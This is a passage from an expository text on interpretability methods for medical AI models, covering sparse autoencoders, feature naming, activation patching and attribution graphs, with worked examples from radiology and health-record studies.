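The reconstruction is exact, and two numbers that each mixed several findings are now a readable list: drain 1, lung edge 1, pacemaker 0. The same encoder fails on a patient with both a drain and a pacemaker, missing the drain and giving the pacemaker only 0.5. This error adds little to the loss if few patients in the training data have both.

As a side effect, the penalty pushes the autoencoder to understate the strength of every feature during training, which is called shrinkage. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0.2, all of it from the penalty. Reducing both feature activations to 0.9 adds an error of 0.01 but cuts the penalty to 0.18, so the total loss falls to 0.19. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) reduces shrinkage with a gated encoder, which uses one calculation to determine which features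 are on and another to estimate their strength. The penalty applies only to the first calculation.

A more serious problem for medicine is that the autoencoder can merge a disease with its treatment. If we add a fourth feature that points in the direction (0.5, 0.87) and stands for a collapsed lung with a drain, it reconstructs this patient's activations by itself, with a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.2. When most collapsed lungs in the data have drains, the penalty favors this merged feature, although we wanted the method to separate the disease from the treatment.

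Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the $K$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then only the reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the remaining activations. However, every input is limited to the same number of active features. With $K = 1$, the autoencoder in the example would have to drop either the drain or the lung edge. Sainsbury and colleagues used this rule with $K = 16$, and Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to three networks that read recordings of the brain's electrical activity. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features across a batch, so a complicated image can use more of them than a simple one.

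A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, must also rebuild the activations from its first few features alone, then from larger and larger sets up to the full dictionary. This encourages the early features to represent broad properties and the later ones to represent finer details.

### Writing X-ray reports from named features

After training, a feature is only a direction with a number attached. To name it, someone collects the inputs that activate it most strongly and works out what they have in common. A radiologist could do this for a few dozen features, but researchers usually use a language model when there are thousands.

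Abdulaal and colleagues used such names to build SAE-Rad, a reporting system. RAD-DINO, the chest X-ray network from the first section, summarises each image in 768 activations. They trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on the summaries of 239,931 X-rays, and on average about 14 features were active per image. For each feature, they found the ten X-rays that activated it most and gave the radiologists' reports on those X-rays to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, which described what the reports had in common. For a new X-ray, SAE-Rad looks up the descriptions of the active features and has the language model combine them into a findings paragraph.

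The system was tested on 3,403 archived X-rays. RadFact uses a language model to check each sentence of the system's report against the radiologist's report, and the CheXpert score measures whether the system's report gets 14 standard findings right. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| System | RadFact | CheXpert, 14 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the report of the most similar training image | 30.0 | 25.5 |
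| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

CheXagent and MAIRA-2 are much larger models trained specifically to interpret X-rays. One specialist radiologist reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports and found clinically significant errors about half as often in SAE-Rad's reports as in those of CheXagent and the copying method.

These results would be hard to explain if the names were arbitrary, so many of the names must carry real information about the image. But a good average score doesn't show that any particular name is accurate. In the one naming session that Abdulaal and colleagues print, eight of the ten reports described an enlarged heart or heart outline, five of those eight also described an abnormal aorta, and two mentioned neither. Claude named the feature as both an enlarged heart and abnormalities of the aorta, which fits only half of the ten.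 Its instructions were to give the most specific description possible and to join multiple elements with "and".

Another weakness of naming features from reports is that it is least reliable for shortcuts the reports don't mention. Radiologists write about findings and devices, but rarely about how dark the whole image is or which scanner took it. If a feature responds to a scanner that serves a ward full of sick patients, their reports may well share a finding, and the language model could name the feature after that finding instead of the scanner.

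### How often the names fail

A feature's name is easier to trust if it can be used to predict which new examples activate the feature. In a detection test, a judge, usually another language model, makes these predictions from the name and a set of new examples.

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* applies this test to nearly every feature of a 16,384-feature Matryoshka autoencoder trained on the middle layer of MAIRA-2. GPT-4o named each feature from 50 examples, and the researchers tested the name on up to 200 others, half of which activated the feature if enough such examples existed. They scored each name by F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's picks that were right) with recall (the share of activating examples the judge picked).

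Only 288 names, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75, while about 7,500, or 46%, scored below 0.5. The researchers treat 0.5 as the score for random guessing, but a name can score higher than that without being informative. A name so vague that the judge marks every example as a match has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Vagueness was a problem here, since recall was consistently higher than precision and many of the low-scoring features had nearly identical names about comparing current and earlier images.

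The best names were specific, such as those for the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96) and for tortuous or calcified aortas (0.89). Some high-scoring features were about the writing rather than the patient, such as one for the word "however" (0.93). The naming method may partly explain the low overall success rate. GPT-4o was given only the text and not the X-rays, so it would have had little chance of correctly naming a feature that responds to something visible but unmentioned.

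*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) did use images. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and reports. MedGemma, an open medical model that accepts images, both named the features and took the detection test, where guessing would be right half the time. The best name reached 82% accuracy, and 21 different names reached about 70% or more. Only two names for MedCLIP's own neurons were that accurate, so the autoencoder helped. Accuracy dropped when the researchers shuffled the names among the features, so the results weren't simply luck.

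One of the 21 names, with an accuracy of 73%, describes a severely collapsed right lung with air under the skin and "multiple lines/tubes in place". This looks like the merged feature from the worked example. A doctor who learned that this feature was active still wouldn't know whether the network had detected the collapsed lung or the tubes.

CT and MRI scans in public collections often come without reports. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI images from 1,844 scans. They had MedGemma name features from the images and basic data such as the scan type and the patient's age. A second copy of MedGemma then tried to pick the right name from five candidates. It succeeded for 70 of 100 features from BiomedParse, a network trained on biomedical images, and for 83 of 100 from DINOv3, a general-purpose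 image network, compared with 20 expected from guessing. But the researchers had picked the 100 features from each network whose top images showed the most consistent anatomy, and both copies of MedGemma saw the same images, so names for typical features would probably do worse on new images.

### Checking a name with clinicians

Wesp et al. and Renzulli et al. both acknowledge that experts still need to evaluate the names they gave to features. A clinician can check a name by following the same steps as the detection test. The clinician sees a shuffled set of X-rays, only some of which activate the feature, and uses the name alone to pick out the ones that do. A second clinician repeats the task, because if the two disagree about which images fit, the name is too vague to use.

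The choice of non-activating images strongly affects whether the test catches a wrong name. Suppose a feature responds to chest drains, but someone has named it "collapsed lung". The test uses ten X-rays with drains, eight of which also show a collapse, and ten with neither a drain nor a collapse. A clinician using the wrong name would sort 18 of the 20 correctly. If five of the ten non-activating X-rays instead showed an untreated collapse, the clinician would sort only 13 correctly. Using the name "chest drain", the clinician would sort all 20 correctly in both versions. A random selection of X-rays would contain few untreated collapses, so the wrong name could easily pass a test that used one.

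Clinicians can also rate names directly, without sorting images. This is quicker, but if they judge a name mainly by whether it makes medical sense, they repeat the mistake doctors can make with heat maps.

### Choosing the layer, the dictionary and the network

The autoencoders in these studies differ widely in size and sparsity.

| Network | Input | Activations | Features | Active at once (average) |
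|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (used in SAE-Rad) | Chest X-rays | 768 | 49,152 | 14 |
| MAIRA-2 | Chest X-rays and text | 4,096 | 16,384 | 256 |
| MedCLIP | Chest X-rays | 512 | 8,192 | 16 |
| BiomedParse | CT and MRI | 1,536 | 8,192 | 160 |
| DINOv3 | CT and MRI | 1,024 | 8,192 | 40 |
| FlatASCEND | Health records | 384 | 3,072 | 16 |

A network's early layers stay close to the input, and deeper layers combine information from it. Sainsbury and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder at each of ten points in FlatASCEND. On a set of outpatient records, 45.7% of the features at the first point responded to only one type of event, such as a particular lab result. By layer 6, only 0.5% did, and the average feature responded to about 30 types. One layer-6 feature from the MIMIC-IV records responded to high troponin, a sign of heart muscle damage, along with a high white blood cell count.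 It predicted death better than any other single feature.

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* also studied a network trained on MIMIC-IV and found combined patterns of this kind, including single features that may correspond to known clinical syndromes. It compared the features with groups of diagnosis codes held back for this purpose.

Deeper features are more interesting but less dependable. On the outpatient records, the autoencoder reproduced nearly all of the variation in the activations at the first point and 85% at layer 6. When Sainsbury and colleagues retrained it from different random starting points, 42% of the features at the first point had a close match in every run, but only 21% did at layer 6. They advise against treating individual features as robust biomarkers. A hospital monitoring a "troponin feature" could lose it by retraining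 the autoencoder.

*Dictionary size.* A small dictionary forces different properties to share a feature, while a large one may split one property across several features. *Glyph* (2026), which describes an autoencoder for clinical data, calls the second problem feature splitting and notes that it can leave out the broader concepts. Abdulaal and colleagues tried dictionaries 32, 64 and 128 times the size of the input, and the reports scored 29.5, 33.8 and 32.2 on RadFact. Larger dictionaries also have more features to name. For MAIRA-2, a dictionary 16 times the input size gave the best reconstruction, but the researchers chose one four times the input size, partly because of the number of language-model calls needed for naming.

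*Sparsity.* Allowing more active features improves the reconstruction. In FlatASCEND's layer 6, raising $K$ from 8 to 32 increased the share of the variation reproduced from 67% to 94%, while quadrupling the dictionary's size hardly changed it. But a list of 256 active features is much harder to read than a list of 14. Wesp and colleagues found a similar trade-off in DINOv3, where the setting with the most consistent features ranked only 11th of the 32 they tried for preserving the network's performance.

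Short lists of features lose information. With just ten features, Wesp and colleagues recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUROC of 0.907 on tasks such as recognising organs. That is about 0.80, or roughly 73% of the network's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. The loss was worse in the mortality test on MIMIC-IV, where a classifier using the autoencoder's features reached 0.836, below even the 0.864 from counting events.

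A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features, since Wesp and colleagues reproduced up to 91.5% of the variation in a network with random weights. Part of the dictionary may also go unused, as with MedCLIP, where 30% of the features never activated.

Wesp and colleagues found clearer medical features in DINOv3, a general-purpose network, than in BiomedParse, which was trained on medical images. They scored features by how consistently the images that activated them most showed the same few organs. Scores ranged across the settings from 0.36 to 0.71 for DINOv3 and from 0.04 to 0.39 for BiomedParse. The two networks also differ in design, so training data may not be the reason for the difference. The scans excluded pathological cases, so this result concerns the recognition of organs and scan types. A general-purpose network could do well at that and still have poor features for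 early cancer.

### Information that the prediction may not use

The MAIRA-2 study also tried steering the model. The researchers added a feature's direction, multiplied by ten, to the model's activations at every step of writing the report. If a feature named for pleural effusion controls what the model writes about effusions, the steered report should mention an effusion and otherwise stay the same.

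Steering a feature rarely changed a report only in the intended way. A language model compared the original and steered versions of 7,906 reports. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way and in no other. About 35% didn't change at all, and most of the rest changed in unrelated ways. One feature had a well-supported name (F1 of 0.86) about notifying someone of findings by telephone. In one report, steering it added mentions of a small collapsed lung and a second pleural effusion, but not of a telephone call.

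The researchers suggest several possible causes, including poorly separated features and a crude steering method. But the detection test only checks when a feature is active, so a name can pass it without describing how the feature affects the output.

The autoencoder's training loss compares the activations with their reconstruction and doesn't involve the network's prediction, so a feature may have no effect on that prediction. If a layer records the patient's sex and no later layer uses it, the autoencoder still has to represent sex to keep the reconstruction error low, and the resulting feature could be easy to name. Probes have the same limitation, as the first section showed. In FlatASCEND, removing the features that responded to slow blood clotting changed the network's predictions about warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, no more than removing random features could.

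The autoencoder's dictionary can also miss information that the network represents. The loss barely penalizes the autoencoder for omitting a small activation, even if a later layer multiplies that activation by a large weight. On the outpatient records, a linear model that used FlatASCEND's activations explained 67% of the variation in length of stay, but one that used the autoencoder's features explained only 13%. The dictionary was missing most of that information, so if it had no feature for scanner type, for example, that wouldn't prove that the network doesn't use scanner type.

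MAIRA-2's chest-tube feature is good evidence that the model represents chest tubes. But when the model reports a collapsed lung, we could only learn whether the tube contributed to that sentence by intervening on the feature.

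## Testing which internal components cause the prediction

Researchers intervene on a component, such as MAIRA-2's chest-tube feature, in two main ways. Ablation removes the component's contribution, for instance by setting its activations to zero. Activation patching replaces its activations with those the network computed for a different input. The component can be a layer, one position in a layer, a feature or an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between positions in the input).

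### Running a patching experiment

The researcher first needs a matched pair of inputs that differ in one property and produce different outputs. Suppose a classifier flags a collapsed lung in an X-ray with a chest drain, but not in a copy with the drain erased. Researchers call the original the clean input and the copy the corrupted input. The researcher also chooses an output measure, here the classifier's raw score before it is converted to a probability.

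The experiment then takes three runs, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes. The first two put each X-ray through the network and save the activations. The third processes the corrupted X-ray again, but with one component's activation replaced by its value from the clean run. If the clean score is 2.0, the corrupted score is −1.0 and the patched score is 0.8, the restored fraction is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{0.8 - (-1.0)}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.6$$

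A fraction of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. A negative fraction means it moved the score the wrong way. The fraction is unreliable when the clean and corrupted scores are close. For example, if the gap is 0.1, a change of 0.3 gives a fraction of 3. Researchers therefore look for pairs with a clear gap. They repeat the swap for each layer and position and average the results over many pairs.

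The result also depends on the output measure. Converted to probabilities, the three scores are 0.88, 0.27 and 0.69, and the restored fraction becomes 0.69. If the researcher records only whether the classifier flags the image, the same swap counts as a full restoration, because the raw score of 0.8 is above the threshold of 0. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including at least one continuous measure based on raw scores, since probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

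### Necessary and sufficient causes

The swap can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether the component was necessary for the output, while the original direction tests whether it is sufficient to restore the output. The answers can differ, for example, in a network with two units, A and B, that are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run.

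| Rule | A set to 0 in the clean run | A set to 1 in the corrupted run | Unit A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either unit is 1 | Still flags | Flags | Sufficient but not necessary |
| Flag only if both units are 1 | Doesn't flag | Doesn't flag | Necessary but not sufficient |

A researcher who tested only one direction would miss unit A under one of the two rules. "Sufficient" here means sufficient while the rest of the corrupted run stays in place. If erasing the drain leaves a displaced lung edge in the image, a drain feature might restore the flag only because the edge is still there.

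### The gradient shortcut

A model with 34 layers and 256 image positions needs 8,704 patched runs to test every position in every layer for a single pair. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward calculation of gradients:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $m$ is the output measure, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. For a component with many activations, the estimate is the sum of these products.

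This estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the corrupted value and the clean one. Like the pixel gradients behind heat maps, it can therefore be zero for a component that matters. It can also be too large. If the score is 2 × min($a$, 1) and the activation $a$ goes from 0 to 3, the exact effect is 2 because the score stops rising at $a$ = 1, but the estimate is 2 × 3 = 6.

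The shortcut's accuracy varies between networks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared it with exact patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The two methods' results agreed closely in one model (a correlation of 0.946, where 1 is perfect) but were almost unrelated in the other (0.089). When the researchers reversed a direction in the instruction, such as changing "left" to "right", the shortcut estimated almost no effect at four of the second model's layers where exact patching found a strong one.

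Researchers therefore need to test the shortcut's candidates with exact patching before treating them as causes. This removes false positives but doesn't find causes that the shortcut missed, so a random sample of the low-ranked components is worth patching too.

### Choosing the replacement

Zero is a good replacement only if it is a normal value for the activation. Suppose a unit records the overall brightness of an X-ray on a scale where real images fall between 4 and 6, and the next layer subtracts 5 to detect unusually dark images. Setting the unit to zero makes the result −5, while real images give results between −1 and 1, so the network's response reveals little about its ordinary behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, warns that zero ablation creates unnatural activations by construction.

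Mean ablation uses the average instead, in this case 5, and the next layer responds as it would to an ordinary image. But an average can be unrealistic too. For example, the toy classifier's drain unit averages 0.5 but only outputs 0 or 1. Resampling copies the value from a randomly chosen image and averages the effect over many draws. Each copied value is realistic by itself but may not fit the other activations in the run.

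Researchers also have to choose how to corrupt the input. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added enough random noise to the image information in five models to reduce their accuracy to chance, then restored one component at a time. Noise hides everything in the image, so restoring a component can improve the answer by bringing back any useful visual information. If the two inputs are instead realistic images that differ only in the drain, restoring a component can only bring back information about the drain.

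*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes the corrupted input as essentially defining the task. In its experiments on multiple-choice questions, one kind of corrupted input changes the letter of the correct option and another changes the content, so the two can point to different components. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the corruption method and the output measure can change the conclusion, and gives tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model outside its normal behaviour.

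### Why matched scans are hard to make

A researcher can change one word in a sentence and leave the rest alone, but a hospital can't take the same chest X-ray with and without a drain. In an X-ray of the same patient from before the drain went in, the lung is probably more collapsed and the patient may be lying differently. Another patient has different anatomy, and may also differ in age or have been imaged on a different scanner. If restoring a component changes the score, any of these differences could be responsible.

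This is a particular problem for shortcuts. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) includes an X-ray that a classifier wrongly labelled as a pneumothorax, and all four explanation methods tried on it highlighted the chest tube. To find the components that carried this signal, a researcher would ideally compare it with the same X-ray without the tube. Editing software could paint over the tube, but might leave an unnaturally smooth strip or alter the lung edge beside it. A similar edit where there is no tube would show how much the editing itself changes the score.

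Patching also copies activations between matching positions, so the two scans must line up. Even when they do, the activations at one position can contain information from elsewhere in the image. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested networks that count objects, using simple images of a square with or without a rectangle. Copying the activations at the square's position from the one-object image into the two-object image changed the answer from 2 to 1, although both images contained the square. This happened in the middle layers, where the activations at the square's position must have contained information about the total number of objects. In a chest X-ray, activations at the lung edge could contain information about a drain several centimetres away.

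### A feature that changes MedGemma's answers

A researcher can avoid these problems by keeping the scan fixed and changing only the question. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) did this with 26,850 questions about archived chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-4 paraphrased each question, and 92,856 paraphrases remained after another language model checked that the meaning stayed the same. Depending on the model tested, between 3% and 37% of the paraphrases changed the answer.

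For the patching experiment, they collected 158 cases in which MedGemma 4B changed its yes-or-no answer when the wording changed. Their output measure was the margin, the raw score for "yes" minus the raw score for "no". A sparse autoencoder split the activations at layer 17 of 34 into 16,384 features, and feature 3818 was consistently among those that changed most between the two wordings. They then removed only that feature's change:

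$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{para}} - (f_{\text{para}} - f_{\text{orig}})\,d$$

Here $h_{\text{para}}$ is the vector of activations for the paraphrase, $f$ is the feature's activation for each wording, and $d$ is the feature's direction. The original question is the clean input, and the paraphrase is the corrupted one.

A companion paper, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), gives one example. "Is there pleural effusion?" gave a margin of 8.75, a confident yes, while "Is pleural fluid present?" gave −0.625, a narrow no. The feature rose from 0 to 268 from the first question to the second. Removing that rise brought the margin up to 2.0, which changed the answer back to yes. The restored fraction was 2.625 / 9.375, or 28%.

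Across all 158 cases, the removal restored 44.8% of the margin on average (95% confidence interval 40.1% to 49.5%) and changed the answer back in 23. In the example, restoring 28% was enough because the paraphrase's margin was only just below zero. The removal restored more than half of the margin in 62 cases, but at least 39 of these kept the changed answer, since only 23 answers changed back in total. It restored less than a quarter in 43 cases, and in these the feature had usually changed less. The average may be slightly too high because the researchers identified the feature from the same 158 cases.

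Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the same removal on 158 cases where the answer hadn't changed, and the margin moved by only 0.03 on average. This control is weaker than it looks because there was usually nothing to remove. In the companion paper, feature 3818 changed in only 3 of 30 such pairs.

They used a better control when they tried to reduce the problem by clamping the feature, which means holding it at zero for every question. They compared this with clamping another feature and with rewriting every question in one standard form ("Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?"). A question counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer.

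| Change to MedGemma 4B | Flipped, US data | Accuracy, US data | Flipped, Spanish data | Accuracy, Spanish data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Clamp another feature (control) | 15.4% | 78.1% | 42.2% | 69.0% |
| Clamp feature 3818 | 10.8% | 76.9% | 33.8% | 67.6% |
| Standard question | 12.4% | 77.6% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Clamp 3818 and standard question | 9.2% | 76.1% | 30.5% | 66.8% |

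On the US data, the control feature had an average activation similar to that of feature 3818 but no relationship to flips, and clamping it made almost no difference. Simultaneously clamping the five other features that best predicted flips reduced flips only to 14.1%. So a feature can predict an error without contributing much to it.

Clamping feature 3818 made the model more consistent without making it ignore the image. The share of answers that stayed the same with a blank image fell slightly, from 66.4% to 63.1%. This check is important because the larger MedGemma 27B changed fewer answers than the 4B model but gave the same answer without the image 85% of the time. However, the clamp reduced accuracy somewhat, and rewriting the question achieved most of the benefit without looking inside the model.

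We also don't know what feature 3818 represents. *PSF-Med* describes it as a response to formal wording and lists "Does this show X?" among the casual questions for which its activation stays below 50. In the companion paper, its activation is 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and 0 for the formal question "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude from this that the feature distinguishes questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. But its activation was also 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?", which is about presence. The patching result doesn't depend on either interpretation.

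The place where a cause shows up is also not necessarily the best place to correct it. In the companion paper, retraining layers 0 to 10 reduced the differences in margin between paraphrases more than retraining layers 15 to 19, which surround the feature. All of this evidence comes from one model and one layer, with yes-or-no questions about archived images.

### A small group of features in a mammogram model

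Feature 3818 accounted for less than half of the margin on average, and a prediction may depend on several features together. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) tested groups of features in Mammo-CLIP, a network trained on mammograms and radiology reports. The experiments used a public collection of about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients and covered masses and suspicious calcifications (calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer).

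An autoencoder converted the 2,048 activations at each position in the last layer into 16,384 features. Nakka ranked these by their average activation, once for images with the finding and once for images without it, and combined the top features from both lists into one group. One experiment set every feature outside this group to zero, and another set only the features in the group to zero.

In several settings, keeping only the top ten features from each list brought the AUROC close to its original level. With all features in place, the fine-tuned models scored 0.979 for calcifications and 0.855 for masses. Zeroing more than the top ten caused a sharp drop. The top features were therefore nearly sufficient for the classification, and they also seemed necessary.

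The evidence that the network needed these particular features is weaker, because Nakka reports no comparison with other groups of features. Ranking by average activation selects the most active features, so zeroing them removes much of the layer's total activity, and that alone could lower the AUROC. A fair control would remove the same amount of activity from features outside the group.

One member of the group, feature 15699, responded to the background of the image whether or not there were calcifications. Nakka takes this as evidence that the network relies partly on irrelevant cues, which is possible, but the experiments never changed this feature by itself. If it has about the same value in every image, it adds about the same amount to every score and so has little effect on the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Zeroing this feature alone would show whether the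 network uses it to distinguish the images.

### When a swap changes nothing

A component can look irrelevant because another one takes over when it is disabled. Suppose unit A turns on when a chest drain is visible, and unit B turns on only when a drain is visible and A is off. Zeroing A turns on B, which keeps the score the same. Zeroing B has no effect because it was already off. The score changes only when both are zeroed, which shows that the prediction depends on the drain. Copying A's activation from a run with a drain into one without would also reveal its effect, which is a good reason to patch in both directions. Researchers call this self-repair, and Wulff and Cangelosi suggest it may explain some unexpected effects in the late layers of their robot models.

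*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) shows that the effect measured for one component generally includes its interactions with others. In a well-studied part of GPT-2, an older language model, this caused single-component patching to miss some components and overstate the importance of others. Testing combinations would help, but there are too many to test them all. A model with 36 layers and two components per layer has 72 components, which make 2,556 pairs and 59,640 groups of three.

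Several components can also carry the same information at once. When Liu and colleagues restored groups of components in their five models, the joint effect averaged only 0.32 times the sum of the individual effects, ignoring their signs. Adding up single-component results would therefore overstate a group's influence about threefold.

A null result can also come from the design of the swap. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, studied three general-purpose vision-language models that answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photo. Zhang applied each model's final output step to its middle layers to see which word each layer favoured. In 68% to 91% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, at least one middle layer favoured the correct word. Yet patching those layers corrected 0 of 50 answers in one model, 0 of 44 in another and at most 1 of 50 in the third,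 for any single choice of layer and position. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer doesn't cause the final one.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. For example, when the right answer was "yes" but the model said "no", Zhang copied in activations from a photo where the model had correctly said "no", and counted a success only if the output became "yes". This was meant to avoid importing the right answer. But activations from a "no" photo would probably keep the output at "no" even if the patched layer fully controlled it.

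It is also doubtful how much information the middle layers held about the correct answer. In errors where the correct answer was "yes", they favoured "yes" at some point in 95% to 100% of cases, but in errors where it was "no", they favoured "no" in under 5%. Layers that favour "yes" regardless of the photo would produce the same pattern.

One attention head was an exception, where the swap corrected 13 of 50 answers. In a second sample, the swap corrected 16 of 50, while copying in a neighbouring head's activations corrected none. But random noise of the same size corrected 7, so some of the effect may have come from disrupting the head rather than from the information in the new activations.

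A more direct test of the middle layers would start with photos where the model correctly says "yes" and replace activations in those layers with ones from photos where it correctly says "no". If the output changed to "no", that would show that those layers have a causal effect on the answer. If it didn't, Zhang's conclusion would be much more convincing, at least for the layers and positions tested.

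## Tracing the steps from input to output

Patching finds individual causes, such as the feature that changes MedGemma's answers. To explain how a model gets from a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis, researchers also need to know which causes affect which others. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce one of the network's behaviours.

### Pruning connections

Researchers found the first circuits by hand, guessing which components mattered and testing each guess. Conmy and colleagues then automated the search with a program that works backwards from the output, one connection at a time (recounted in Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). The program replaces a connection's signal with the signal from a corrupted input and measures the output again. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, the program deletes the connection. The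 remaining connections form the circuit.

In the toy pneumothorax classifier, the extra unit for the patient's sex has no weight in the score. For the treated patient with a collapsed lung, replacing the drain unit's signal changes the score by 2, replacing the lung-edge unit's signal changes it by 1, and replacing the sex unit's signal doesn't change it. A threshold of 0.5 leaves a circuit with the drain and lung-edge units, while a threshold of 1.5 leaves only the drain unit. The circuit therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of threshold.

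Each test requires running the network again, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes a way to do this with only one forward pass and one backward pass.

A larger problem is that the components are often whole layers or attention heads, which have many unrelated functions. A circuit might show that a head in layer 12 affects layer 20 without showing whether the signal concerns a symptom, a drug or punctuation. Researchers would rather build circuits from features they can name.

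### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders provide such features, but they make the connections hard to calculate. Besides attention heads, each layer of a typical language model has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position in the text separately. A feature before the MLP affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's response depends on what else is active.

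Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this with transcoders in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024). A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, rather than to reconstruct its own input.

Because the transcoder imitates the whole calculation, it can replace the MLP. Each feature reads one direction from the layer's input and writes another to its output. If one feature writes (2, 1) and a later one reads (0.5, 1), the direct connection between them has a weight of 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2, so each unit of the first feature's activation adds 2 to the second feature's input.

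Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can write to its own layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains from input to output, because one feature can replace a series of near-identical features that pass the same information from layer to layer. The average path fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features affected each other, and finally the output, for one input. To build one, the researchers first replace every MLP in the model with transcoder features. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original model on only 50% of test prompts.

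They therefore make two corrections for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's imitation, and they fix the attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other) at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is now a simple product:

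$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection, including any route through the fixed attention patterns. Suppose a language model processes a note about a patient with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and one of its features stands for a collapsed lung.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Direct effect | Share of input |
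|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden chest pain | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 60% |
| Breathlessness | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Transcoder error | | | 0.4 | 10% |
| Total | | | 4.0 | 100% |

The researchers calculate a feature's influence on the final answer by multiplying the shares along each path and adding the results. If chest pain supplies 0.6 of the input to the collapsed-lung feature, and that feature supplies 0.5 of the input to the word "drain", then chest pain's influence on "drain" along this path is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

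Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph. By default, they keep the features that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, and then the most important connections among them. One graph shrank to 55 nodes this way and scored 0.70 on a measure of how much of the important nodes' input it still explained. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87 but left much more to read.

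A researcher then groups features that play the same role, such as three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it by intervening on that model. The researchers suppress a group of features, often by setting each activation to the negative of its normal value, and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. In a broader test, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. For individual case studies, however, they typically tried the intervention at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes confirmation more likely.

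### An unstated diagnosis

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model has to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about.

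The model's most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria", which is protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but the graph contained a group of features that normally respond to the word or to discussions of the condition.

The patient's pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by her blood pressure. Her other symptoms and the liver result contributed less. The preeclampsia features activated features for further signs of the condition, including the two most likely answers. The model also had active features for a competing diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

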